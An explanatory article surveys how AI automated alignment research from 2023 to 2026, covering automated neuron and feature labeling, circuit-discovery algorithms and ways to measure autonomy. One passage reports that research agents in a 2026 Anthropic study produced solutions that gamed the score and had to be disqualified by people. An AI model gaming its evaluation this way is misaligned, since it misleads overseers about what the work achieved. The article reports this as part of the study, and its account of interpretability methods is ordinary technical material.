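# Which alignment research tasks AI has automated, and with how much autonomy (2023 to 2026)

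## What counts as an alignment research task, and how to measure autonomy

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to detect when they do not. Since 2023, language models have taken over parts of this work. They have described the inner components of other models, searched models for hidden flaws, written experiment code and, in 2026, looked for new training methods.

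These cases differ considerably in how much the AI had to decide. In a bounded task, a person sets the question, the method and the form of the answer, and the AI supplies only the answer. In open-ended pursuit, the AI decides what to investigate, how, and when to stop. The question for 2023 to 2026 is which of the two produced most of the useful results. If bounded tasks did, people still have to divide alignment research into pieces that a model can complete, and the number of people who can do that limits the pace. If open-ended pursuit did, computing power could partly substitute for researchers.

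### The plan to automate alignment research

In 2022, before most of these systems existed, Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed that the field aim for what he called a minimal viable product for alignment. This would be an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He thought it was within reach partly because the field had more ideas than people to pursue them, and partly because judging an idea is often easier than having it, so people could pick the good proposals from a very large number written by AI. He also warned that such a system would probably speed up ordinary machine-learning research, because day-to-day alignment experiments look much like it.

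The argument depends mostly on the claim about judging. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that this claim holds for some essential alignment research tasks, because human judgment is systematically flawed on them. More proposals on those tasks would then bring more unnoticed errors. Leike argued in 2022 that people who cannot recognize a good proposal have the same problem with proposals written by humans. That is true, but it does not make machine-written proposals any safer.

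In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and announced a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the effort over that period. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the team would first train the human-level researcher, then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence. To check that first researcher, the team wanted to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and to automate the search for bad behavior and for its traces inside the network. It also planned to train misaligned models on purpose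 to see whether its tests would catch them.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that the company no longer had a separate superalignment team. Fortune (2024) also reported that OpenAI had moved the team's work into its other research teams.

### The steps of a research project

Some alignment research is pure theory, but the part that AI has begun to take over is mostly empirical. An empirical project has five steps. Suppose a researcher wants to study sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to go along with a user's beliefs even when they are wrong.

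1. Choose a question. Will a chatbot that knows the capital of Australia still answer Canberra after the user insists on Sydney?
2. Design a method. The researcher decides to put 500 factual questions to the chatbot twice, once plainly and once with a confident wrong answer from the user, and to count how often the reply changes.
3. Write and run the code. A script sends the thousand prompts and stores the replies.
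4. Interpret. The chatbot changes its reply in a fifth of the cases. Perhaps it flatters the user, or perhaps it was never sure of those facts.
5. Judge whether the result holds. The researcher tries new questions and a second chatbot, and asks whether behavior on trivia tells anyone much about behavior on medical advice.

Code is the easiest of these to check, since a script that fails usually fails visibly. Interpretation has no such test, and Bowkis and colleagues call this kind of work "fuzzy", in contrast to "crisp" work, on which experts reliably agree. The steps also overlap, because whoever writes the code makes dozens of small decisions along the way. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI attacks a model to expose its faults. A person or an AI has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read a given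 transcript and how to present the results, even though the task looks crisp.

A few alignment problems have solutions that can be scored automatically. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) calls such problems outcome-gradable and notes that most current alignment research is not. A machine can do some of the judging on these tasks, but people still have to decide whether the score measures what they care about.

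### Basic terms

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units, called neurons, that pass numbers to one another. The number a neuron produces for a given piece of text is its activation. For example, one neuron might have high activations on words about cooking and activations near zero elsewhere. A single neuron can often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also look for features. A feature is a direction in the network's activations, in practice a weighted combination of many neurons, that responds to one recognizable pattern.

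A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out one behavior. For example, some neurons might respond to a full stop, and others further on might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter. These neurons and the connections between them would form a circuit for starting sentences.

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop, where the model chooses a step, carries it out with a tool such as code execution, reads the result, and chooses the next step. The scaffold is the code, tools, prompts and memory that make this possible. A scaffold can fix the order of steps or leave it to the model, so the same model may have much more freedom in one scaffold than in another.

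### Four decisions

Most definitions of autonomy concern how far a system runs without people. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. They accept that an agent whose only tool is a calculator can have high autonomy if it does sums in the background all day. They use "agency" for the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which the calculator agent has little of.

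For a research project the more telling facts are who made which decisions. Four of them cover the five steps:

- Who sets the question?
- Who chooses the method?
- Who carries it out?
- Who judges the result, which includes interpreting it?

In a bounded task the AI only carries out the work, while in open-ended research it also chooses the question and the method, and judges the results at least enough to know when to stop. Much real work falls between the two.

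*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), which concerns machines that run physical experiments, uses nearly the same four questions. Other schemes rank autonomy in levels. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has six, from AI as an ordinary computational tool to a system that identifies important scientific problems on its own. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper about an open model for mathematics and search, has five, and a system reaches the top level when it begins to form its own research objectives.

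Autonomy ladders are useful for comparing whole systems, but decisions don't pass to the AI in the fixed order that a single number suggests. In the *ZGCM-1* project, agents planned and ran experiments on their own within goals that people had set, but in the design of learning algorithms they mostly followed procedures that people had specified. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, makes the related point that a system can automate research tasks without taking over the scientific judgment.

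Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a property of a deployment. On this view, autonomy depends on the model's behavior, how the user supervises it and how the product is designed, so the same model can fall at different points on an autonomy scale in different deployments.

### Two cases on the scale

In May 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short description of what each neuron in GPT-2, an older model, responds to, and then to score the descriptions. OpenAI presented this as a step towards automating alignment research. In April 2026 Wen and colleagues gave nine agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 five days to find better ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher.

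| Decision | Neuron labeling, 2023 | Research agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question? | People | People, who also chose the score and the data |
| Who chooses the method? | People: the same three steps for every neuron | The agents, from vague starting directions that people wrote |
| Who carries it out? | GPT-4 and a script | The agents |
| Who judges the result? | GPT-4 gave the scores by a fixed procedure; people decided what they were worth | The agents analyzed their own experiments against an automatic score; people checked the methods and tried them on new datasets |

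Research is automated when a machine does the work, and autonomous when the machine also makes the decisions. A project can be highly automated with little autonomy, as when GPT-4 labeled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 but made almost none of the decisions.

The largest change between the two columns is in the choice of method. The agents came up with their own hypotheses, designed small experiments to test them, and dropped the ideas that failed. Wen and colleagues also tried a scaffold with a prescribed sequence (propose ideas, plan, write code, test, train, analyze), and the agents did worse with it than without one. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, and Wen and colleagues tried it both ways and compared the results.

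People still chose the research question, which mattered more than the table can show. Anthropic's own account of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), acknowledges that the team deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, because it has one objective measure of success. People gave the agents only hints about where to start, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, but without these hints the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. People also had to catch and disqualify solutions that gamed the score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) describes a similar division of labor, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

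### Why hours and tool calls are poor substitutes

Hours and actions are easy to count from a log file, but unlike the four decisions, they don't measure how much an agent decided for itself. For example, Wen and colleagues report 800 hours of agent work, which is the total for nine agents running in parallel. Ninety agents running for the same time would have logged ten times as many hours, even if no agent decided more.

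The best-known figure in hours comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents. It estimates how long a task an agent can complete at a given success rate, measuring the task's length by the time a human expert needs for it. METR states that this is not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. For example, they often write in one go the code that a person would write in several rounds. A more capable agent may therefore run for less time and make fewer tool calls for the same work. METR also does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, since they could be split among a thousand workers. By that standard, neuron labeling would not count as a long task, because it consists of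 many small, separate problems.

Measures of autonomy can differ widely, as Anthropic's data on its programming agent, Claude Code, show. METR estimated the time horizon of the model Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, at a 50% success rate. In use, the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and even the 99.9th percentile was only about 42 minutes. The longest stretches nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, and they grew smoothly across model releases. To Anthropic, this suggests that better models were only part of the cause and that users were also delegating more, so the length of uninterrupted work within one product gives some indication of trust.

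A single tool call also reveals little about the project around it. Anthropic had Claude rate the autonomy of nearly a million individual calls on a scale from 1 to 10. Automatic system health checks averaged 8.0 and automatic meeting reminders 7.6, although those agents decide very little, even if they run without anyone's help. The ratings can also miss human involvement, because a person may review an agent's output later, where Anthropic cannot see it. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* makes the same criticism of unattended operating time, which leaves out the people who built the apparatus beforehand and confirmed the findings afterwards.

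Interruptions are a better measure of autonomy than run length or the number of tool calls, provided someone records the reason for each one. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason (35% of cases) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Those stops left the choice of method to a person, which the other two measures would not have shown.

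## 2023 to 2024: language models label neurons and features

To learn what a neuron does, interpretability researchers used to read the texts that activated it most and look for a pattern. One person can do that for a few hundred neurons, but GPT-2 XL has 307,200, and with 1.5 billion parameters it was already a small model by 2023. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) labeled GPT-2 XL's neurons by having GPT-4 read the texts and guess the pattern.

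### Explain, simulate, score

Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. The team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 text excerpts and kept the 20 that most activated each neuron. GPT-4 received such excerpts, with the neuron's activation next to each token (a word or part of a word), and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. In a separate prompt, GPT-4 received only this description and a text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. A script compared these predictions with the real activations.

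Suppose a neuron has the real activations below on a five-token sentence (all numbers are invented). GPT-4 first describes the neuron as responding to "days of the week", and in a later attempt to "days of the week and the time of day after them".

| Token | Real activation | Simulated from "days of the week" | Simulated from the longer description |
|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| meet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
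| on | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| morning | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The score is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated. With real activations a, simulated activations s, and averages ā and s̄, it is

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)² )

For "days of the week", the averages are 3 and 2. The numerator is 60 and the denominator is √(62 × 80), about 70.4, so the score is 0.85. The longer description scores 0.99. Doubling every simulated activation would leave both scores unchanged, because the score depends only on the pattern of activations.

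Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample might contain no activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore mixed excerpts that strongly activated the neuron with random ones. In a stricter test, they replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones inside GPT-2 XL and measured how much the model's output changed. This test took too much compute to use widely, and they found that the correlation approximated its results reasonably well.

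### Results on GPT-2

Of the 307,200 neurons, more than 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the description accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activations. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, with an average of 0.147 in layer 10, for example. Most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to describe many of the interesting ones. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

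Scores also fell in later layers and in larger models. This was a poor result because OpenAI hoped the method would keep pace with AI development, though the company expected better explainer models to offset the decline.

OpenAI raised the scores by having GPT-4 revise its descriptions. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to a description, the researchers' code checked how the neuron responded to them, and GPT-4 used the results to rewrite the description. For the invented neuron above, it might have proposed "every morning", to test whether "morning" activates the neuron when no weekday comes before it. This was the only step where GPT-4 helped choose what data to collect.

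### Do high scores mean good descriptions?

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of OpenAI's descriptions, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 best, which had scores of at least 0.8. They read each one as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the description covers and on nothing else.

For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. On average, the neuron activated on 64% of them. Huang and colleagues then searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and the description covered only 50% of those. One neuron, described as activating on color words, activated in a sentence about a violet and pink sky but not on "magenta". Within this top group, descriptions that GPT-4 scored higher were not more accurate (the correlation was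 −0.1).

A description can score above 0.8 and be this inaccurate because OpenAI's score used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The top five excerpts would all contain "2000", so the error would show only if one of the five random excerpts contained "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%.

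The 50% figure is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI claimed only to describe strong activations. But the same rule makes the 64% figure generous, because even a faint response counted as a success. The neurons still failed to respond to about a third of the words their descriptions covered.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons for what their labels describe. If a neuron carries the year in "The year after 2023 is", then giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the model's answer from 2024 to 2001. They swapped activations this way in groups of neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times or places, in tasks such as converting miles to kilometers and naming a country's capital. On most tasks, swapping the neurons chosen using GPT-4's labels had about the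 same effect as swapping random neurons. The labels did better than chance only for numbers. Neurons that the researchers chose by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the network did contain neurons that used these concepts, but they mostly couldn't be found from the labels.

Some descriptions were also too vague to test properly. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to". It is unclear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes mentions of pasta.

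### From neurons to features

The low scores were partly due to the neurons themselves. Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions that GPT-4 could describe well, and its descriptions of these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. They had optimized the directions for this score, so some of the gain was expected, but the result was consistent with the view that a single neuron often responds to several concepts.

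By 2024 many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Some SAEs have millions of features, too many to label by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI, built Delphi, an open-source pipeline that labels the features automatically (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2024). Researchers have since tested Delphi against an agent and human experts.

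Delphi also works in one pass. A script collects a feature's activations over 10 million tokens and picks 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B writes a label from them. OpenAI had shown GPT-4 only the strongest activations, while Delphi samples from the whole range. For one feature, the strongest excerpts led to a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. Excerpts from the whole range showed that the feature also responds to "buff" and to Buffy, the television character, and the broader label was right more often (93% against 74% on one test). For another feature, the wider sample led to a worse label, which vaguely described prepositions and left out the feature's actual subject, food.

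The larger change was in the scoring. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator with the label "the word stop" would mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation. Delphi instead uses yes-or-no questions, and two of its tests became common:

- In detection, a scoring model receives the label and five excerpts and decides which of them activate the feature.
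- In fuzzing, the excerpts have some tokens marked, and the scoring model decides whether the marks are on the right tokens.

In the main experiments, half of the excerpts activate the feature, so guessing scores about 0.5. Using both tests helps because a label can score well on one and poorly on the other. For example, Llama labeled one feature as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the feature activates on words like "is", but 0.43 on detection because many sentences contain "is" and the label doesn't specify which of them activate the feature.

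Median scores from Paulo and colleagues:

| What the labels describe | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Features with randomly assigned labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Neurons of Llama 3.1 8B (the 32 most active per token) | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Neurons of Gemma 2 9B (the 32 most active per token) | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| SAE features of Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.83 |

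Human labels for 100 features scored 0.75 and 0.74, practically the same as Llama's. GPT-4's labels had been worse than people's in 2023, so models had caught up, at least on these tests. The tests are fairly easy, however, because most features are active in under 0.1% of the text, so the inactive excerpts rarely resemble the active ones. Paulo and colleagues accept that random excerpts cannot show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in a certain context. Huang and colleagues had found much the same weakness in OpenAI's score.

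Paulo and colleagues also tried to describe features by their effect on the model's output. One feature made the model produce words about reputation, although no simple pattern in the input explained when it was active. Features with poor input-based labels tended to do slightly better on this test, so some of the apparent failures may be features that are easier to describe by their effect on the output.

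Checking the labels cost much more than writing them. Writing labels for a million features cost about $200. Scoring them with Llama 70B would cost about $5,900 for detection and $6,800 for fuzzing, or some sixty times as much for both. OpenAI's simulation method would have cost between $36,000 and $187,000.

### Training models to write descriptions

Delphi used a general-purpose model with a careful prompt. Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, an interpretability lab, instead trained models specifically to describe neurons (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, 2024). They described the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which can have negative as well as positive activations, so each neuron needed two descriptions.

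Choi and colleagues' method is to write many descriptions of a neuron and keep the best. For one neuron, five attempts scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The best description was that the neuron responds to word fragments like "ab" in "stab" and "LAB", while one of the failures was "specific terms related to technical information". To make the method practical, they trained a small simulator to do the scoring, and then trained an explainer on the best descriptions so that it would need fewer attempts.

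Automatic labeling covered all 458,752 neurons in the model's main processing layers and cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. On a sample of 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions had an average correlation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for those written by an expert who was also one of the authors. The automatic method had 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert averaged three. The simulator used for scoring had also been trained on descriptions similar to the automatic ones, which may have favored them. With a simulator that lacked this training, the scores fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's.

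Transluce could describe these neurons about as well as an expert, while Delphi's labels for neurons in nearly the same model barely beat chance. The two scores are on different scales, and the methods differ, but much of the difference probably comes from which excerpts were used for scoring. Choi and colleagues scored Transluce's descriptions mainly on the strongest activations, while Paulo and colleagues scored Delphi's labels on the whole range. Choi and colleagues list their focus on strong activations as a limitation, and add that their descriptions cover what a neuron responds to but not how the model uses it.

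### Automatic labels in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who train a new SAE now often use Delphi's tests as a quality check. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median scores of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing as evidence that its features are interpretable. OpenAI's original correlation score is still in use, for instance in a simulator that Transluce has published for grading feature descriptions. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to describe their own features did so better than other models, even more capable ones.

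In 2026, some researchers returned to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in one open model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata had started OpenAI's labeling project, and recalls that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

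At Goodfire, Cammarata's company, this work mostly reused the tests from 2023 rather than the labels. For *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had agents run experiments on each neuron before describing it, then graded the descriptions by detection and simulation, among other tests. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would activate, though this was the easy version of the test, which uses random text for comparison. More impressively, replacing a neuron's activations with simulated ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off, at least where it was strongly active. This is close to the strict test that OpenAI had found too expensive, and it partly answers the objection that descriptions have no causal force.

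Anthropic's work used the labels to choose neurons, but also showed that a label can omit what a neuron does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) show a neuron that adds the name "John" to the output both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the writer of John's Gospel. Transluce's description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. In *Part 2*, they had either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons for safety tasks, using automatic descriptions, the passages that activated each neuron most, and a readout of what each neuron adds to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

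Researchers still dispute whether neurons are legible enough to label one by one. Christopher Potts, a co-author of the 2023 critique, considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its predictions nearly intact. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if every neuron had a perfect label, explaining one prediction would require reading far more labels for a large model than for a small one.

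### What scale contributed

People made almost all the decisions in these projects, and labeling remained a bounded task. In their contributions statement, Bills and colleagues credit Cammarata with the idea of asking GPT-4 for descriptions, William Saunders with the first version of the simulation and scoring, and Dan Mossing and Steven Bills with the many experiments that settled the prompts. GPT-4 worded each description and, in the revision step, chose some counterexamples. Transluce also automated the choice among 25 candidate descriptions, using a score that people had picked.

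Labeling at scale mainly added coverage. Transluce's expert needed 3.6 minutes per description, so describing every neuron's positive and negative activations by hand would have taken about 55,000 hours, or 27 years of full-time work. Full coverage lets a researcher start from a strange behavior and search for the neurons behind it, as in Transluce's interface. A hand-labeled sample doesn't allow that kind of search, but it is enough for general questions, such as whether features are easier to describe than neurons. Paulo and colleagues ran most of their comparisons on about 500 features.

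Choi and colleagues found that extra attempts at each label raised the score quickly at first and then very little, and Paulo and colleagues got no clear gain from replacing Llama 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All these explainers worked from excerpts that someone else had selected and could not run their own tests. A stronger model would probably have missed John too, because the excerpts show what activates a neuron, not what it adds to the output.

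## 2023 to 2025: algorithms find circuits without a language model

Each label describes only one component, so to explain a whole behavior, researchers also need to find the circuit behind it. From 2023, they used ordinary algorithms to automate much of the search for circuits in language models, and no language model did any of the research.

### Activation patching by hand

Given the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 Small completes the year with a number above 17. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien worked out by hand which of the model's attention heads and MLPs produce this behavior. Attention heads move information between tokens, and MLPs are blocks of neurons that process each token separately.

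The main tool for this kind of work is activation patching. A researcher first runs the model on the normal prompt and measures how strongly it prefers years after 17. The researcher then runs it on a corrupted prompt, in which the war starts in 1501, and saves every activation. Finally, the researcher reruns the normal prompt but overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If the preference for later years drops sharply, that component was carrying information about the start year. If nothing changes, the component probably wasn't necessary here.

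Setting the activation to zero instead can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use and break it for unrelated reasons. Researchers can also patch a single connection, or edge, so that one component receives the corrupted value while the others still receive the normal one.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that several circuit studies had followed the same three steps. First, researchers chose a behavior, a set of prompts and a metric. Second, they decided what to count as a component. Third, they patched repeatedly until only the necessary parts were left. Conmy and colleagues automated the third step, which took the most time.

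### The ACDC algorithm

Their algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), treats the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. It then works as follows:

1. Start with the full graph and a threshold that a person has picked.
2. Go to the output node and take one of the edges leading into it.
3. Patch that edge with its value on the corrupted prompt and compare the model's predictions with those of the original model.
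4. If the predictions have moved away from the original by less than the threshold, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the other edges into this node, then for the node before it, and so on back to the input.

ACDC normally measures the difference in predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the original predictions P and the patched predictions Q, it is

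D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The divergence is 0 when the two models' predictions agree. If the original model gives a 90% chance to a year after 17 and the patched model gives 80%, the divergence over the two outcomes (a year after 17 or not) is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04.

Suppose a tiny model has two components, A and B, and five edges. With a threshold of 0.05 and invented numbers, a run might look like this:

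| Edge tested | Divergence before | Divergence with the edge patched | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | keep |
| A → output | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | delete |
| A → B | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.78 | keep |
| input → B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | delete |
| input → A | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | keep |

The remaining circuit is input → A → B → output. A threshold of 0.025 would also have kept the edge from the input to B. The threshold limits how much distance from the original each deletion can add, but not the total, which is why the final circuit is 0.05 away even though no single deletion added more than 0.03.

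### How well ACDC recovered known circuits

In the war example, which researchers call the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. All 68 were in the circuit that people had found by hand, and they included all five of its component types. Conmy and colleagues counted 262 edges in the manual circuit, so ACDC recovered about a quarter of them. Some of the missing edges may not matter, because Conmy and colleagues had added many of the manual circuit's edges themselves by connecting every component in one group to every component in the next.

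The result also depended on the settings. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at many thresholds and scored how well it separated the manual circuit's edges from the rest, where 1 means perfect separation. On Greater-Than, it scored 0.85 when it used KL divergence, but only 0.46 when it used the task's own metric, the difference in probability between valid and invalid years. The 68-edge circuit came from a run with this second metric at one particular threshold. That circuit is a good result, but a researcher who didn't already know the answer would have had no obvious reason to choose those settings.

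ACDC also tended to miss components that lower the score of the correct answer. The best-studied case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers had found by hand a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task, including a few of these "negative" heads. At one threshold, ACDC found nine heads, all in the manual circuit but none negative. At a threshold about fourteen times lower, it found negative heads, along with many heads that the manual study had not reported. When the metric was the gap between the scores of the two names, ACDC didn't find the negative heads at any threshold, because deleting them improves that metric.

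Backup components cause a different error. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output. Patching the first head doesn't change the output because the second still works, so ACDC deletes the first. The output then depends on the second head, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit works but leaves out half of the mechanism.

Even so, ACDC was useful for a behavior nobody had mapped. Another group applied it to prompts like "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which GPT-2 Small completes with "he". ACDC's circuit passed the information about gender through the gender-neutral word "is". The researchers then examined the unmodified model's attention patterns and ran further patching experiments, which supported this route.

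### Replacing the runs with a gradient

ACDC runs the model once for every edge. A coarse version of the IOI search took eight minutes on one GPU, but some of the larger searches took hours, and GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate runs with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), needs two ordinary runs, one on each prompt, and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to work out how to adjust a network. The backward pass gives the slope for every edge at once, which is how fast the metric would change if that edge's activation moved slightly. The estimated effect of patching an edge is then

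(corrupted activation − normal activation) × slope at the normal activation

If an activation is 2 on the normal prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the slope is 0.1, the estimate is (5 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.3. EAP ranks the edges by the size of this estimate and keeps however many of the top ones the researcher chooses.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from 2 to 5, but it often changes. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates correlated only weakly with the true effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. EAP nevertheless matched the manual circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Inaccurate estimates can still produce a useful ranking if the important edges end up near the top. Syed and colleagues recommended pruning with EAP first and then running ACDC on what was left.

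However, EAP can't use the KL divergence, which is at its minimum of zero before any patching, so the slope is zero for every edge. The same problem can affect single edges with other metrics, if the metric happens to be flat at the normal activation. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addressed this with EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients), which averages the slopes at several blends of the normal and corrupted prompts. With slopes of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 at five blends, the average is 0.2, and the edge above would score 0.6. EAP would have used only the first slope and scored it 0. With five blends, EAP-IG takes about five times as much computation as EAP, still far less than testing each edge.

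Hanna and colleagues also tested circuits differently, by corrupting every edge outside the circuit and measuring how much of the model's performance survived, which researchers call faithfulness. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits had zero faithfulness until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave a low score to an edge the task depends on, from the input to the first MLP. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks. On IOI, though, the faithfulness of both methods' circuits stopped at about 0.6, while circuits built from exact patching soon passed 0.8.

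Both gradient methods score each edge with the rest of the model intact, whereas ACDC tests each edge in a model that has already lost other edges. In the toy model with two interchangeable heads, a method that scores each edge separately could therefore discard both heads.

### A common benchmark

Until 2025, researchers mostly tested new methods on tasks and metrics of their own choosing. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods on four tasks and four language models, up to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and calculated the faithfulness of each. If m is the model's preference for the correct answer over the corrupted prompt's answer, then

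faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything corrupted) / (m of the full model − m with everything corrupted)

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit behaves like the full model. The main score is the average distance from 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better. Some of the results:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Simple multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
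|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

EAP-IG did best on average, though plain EAP was slightly ahead on some tasks. The comparison did not include ACDC. Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues think this may be because it takes so much compute that they had to use fewer examples. It also tests edges only one at a time, so its results may not predict what happens when many are missing.

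The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look because they average over all circuit sizes, from 0% to 100% of the edges. Circuits small enough for a person to study, those with less than a tenth of the edges, make up only a tenth of that range.

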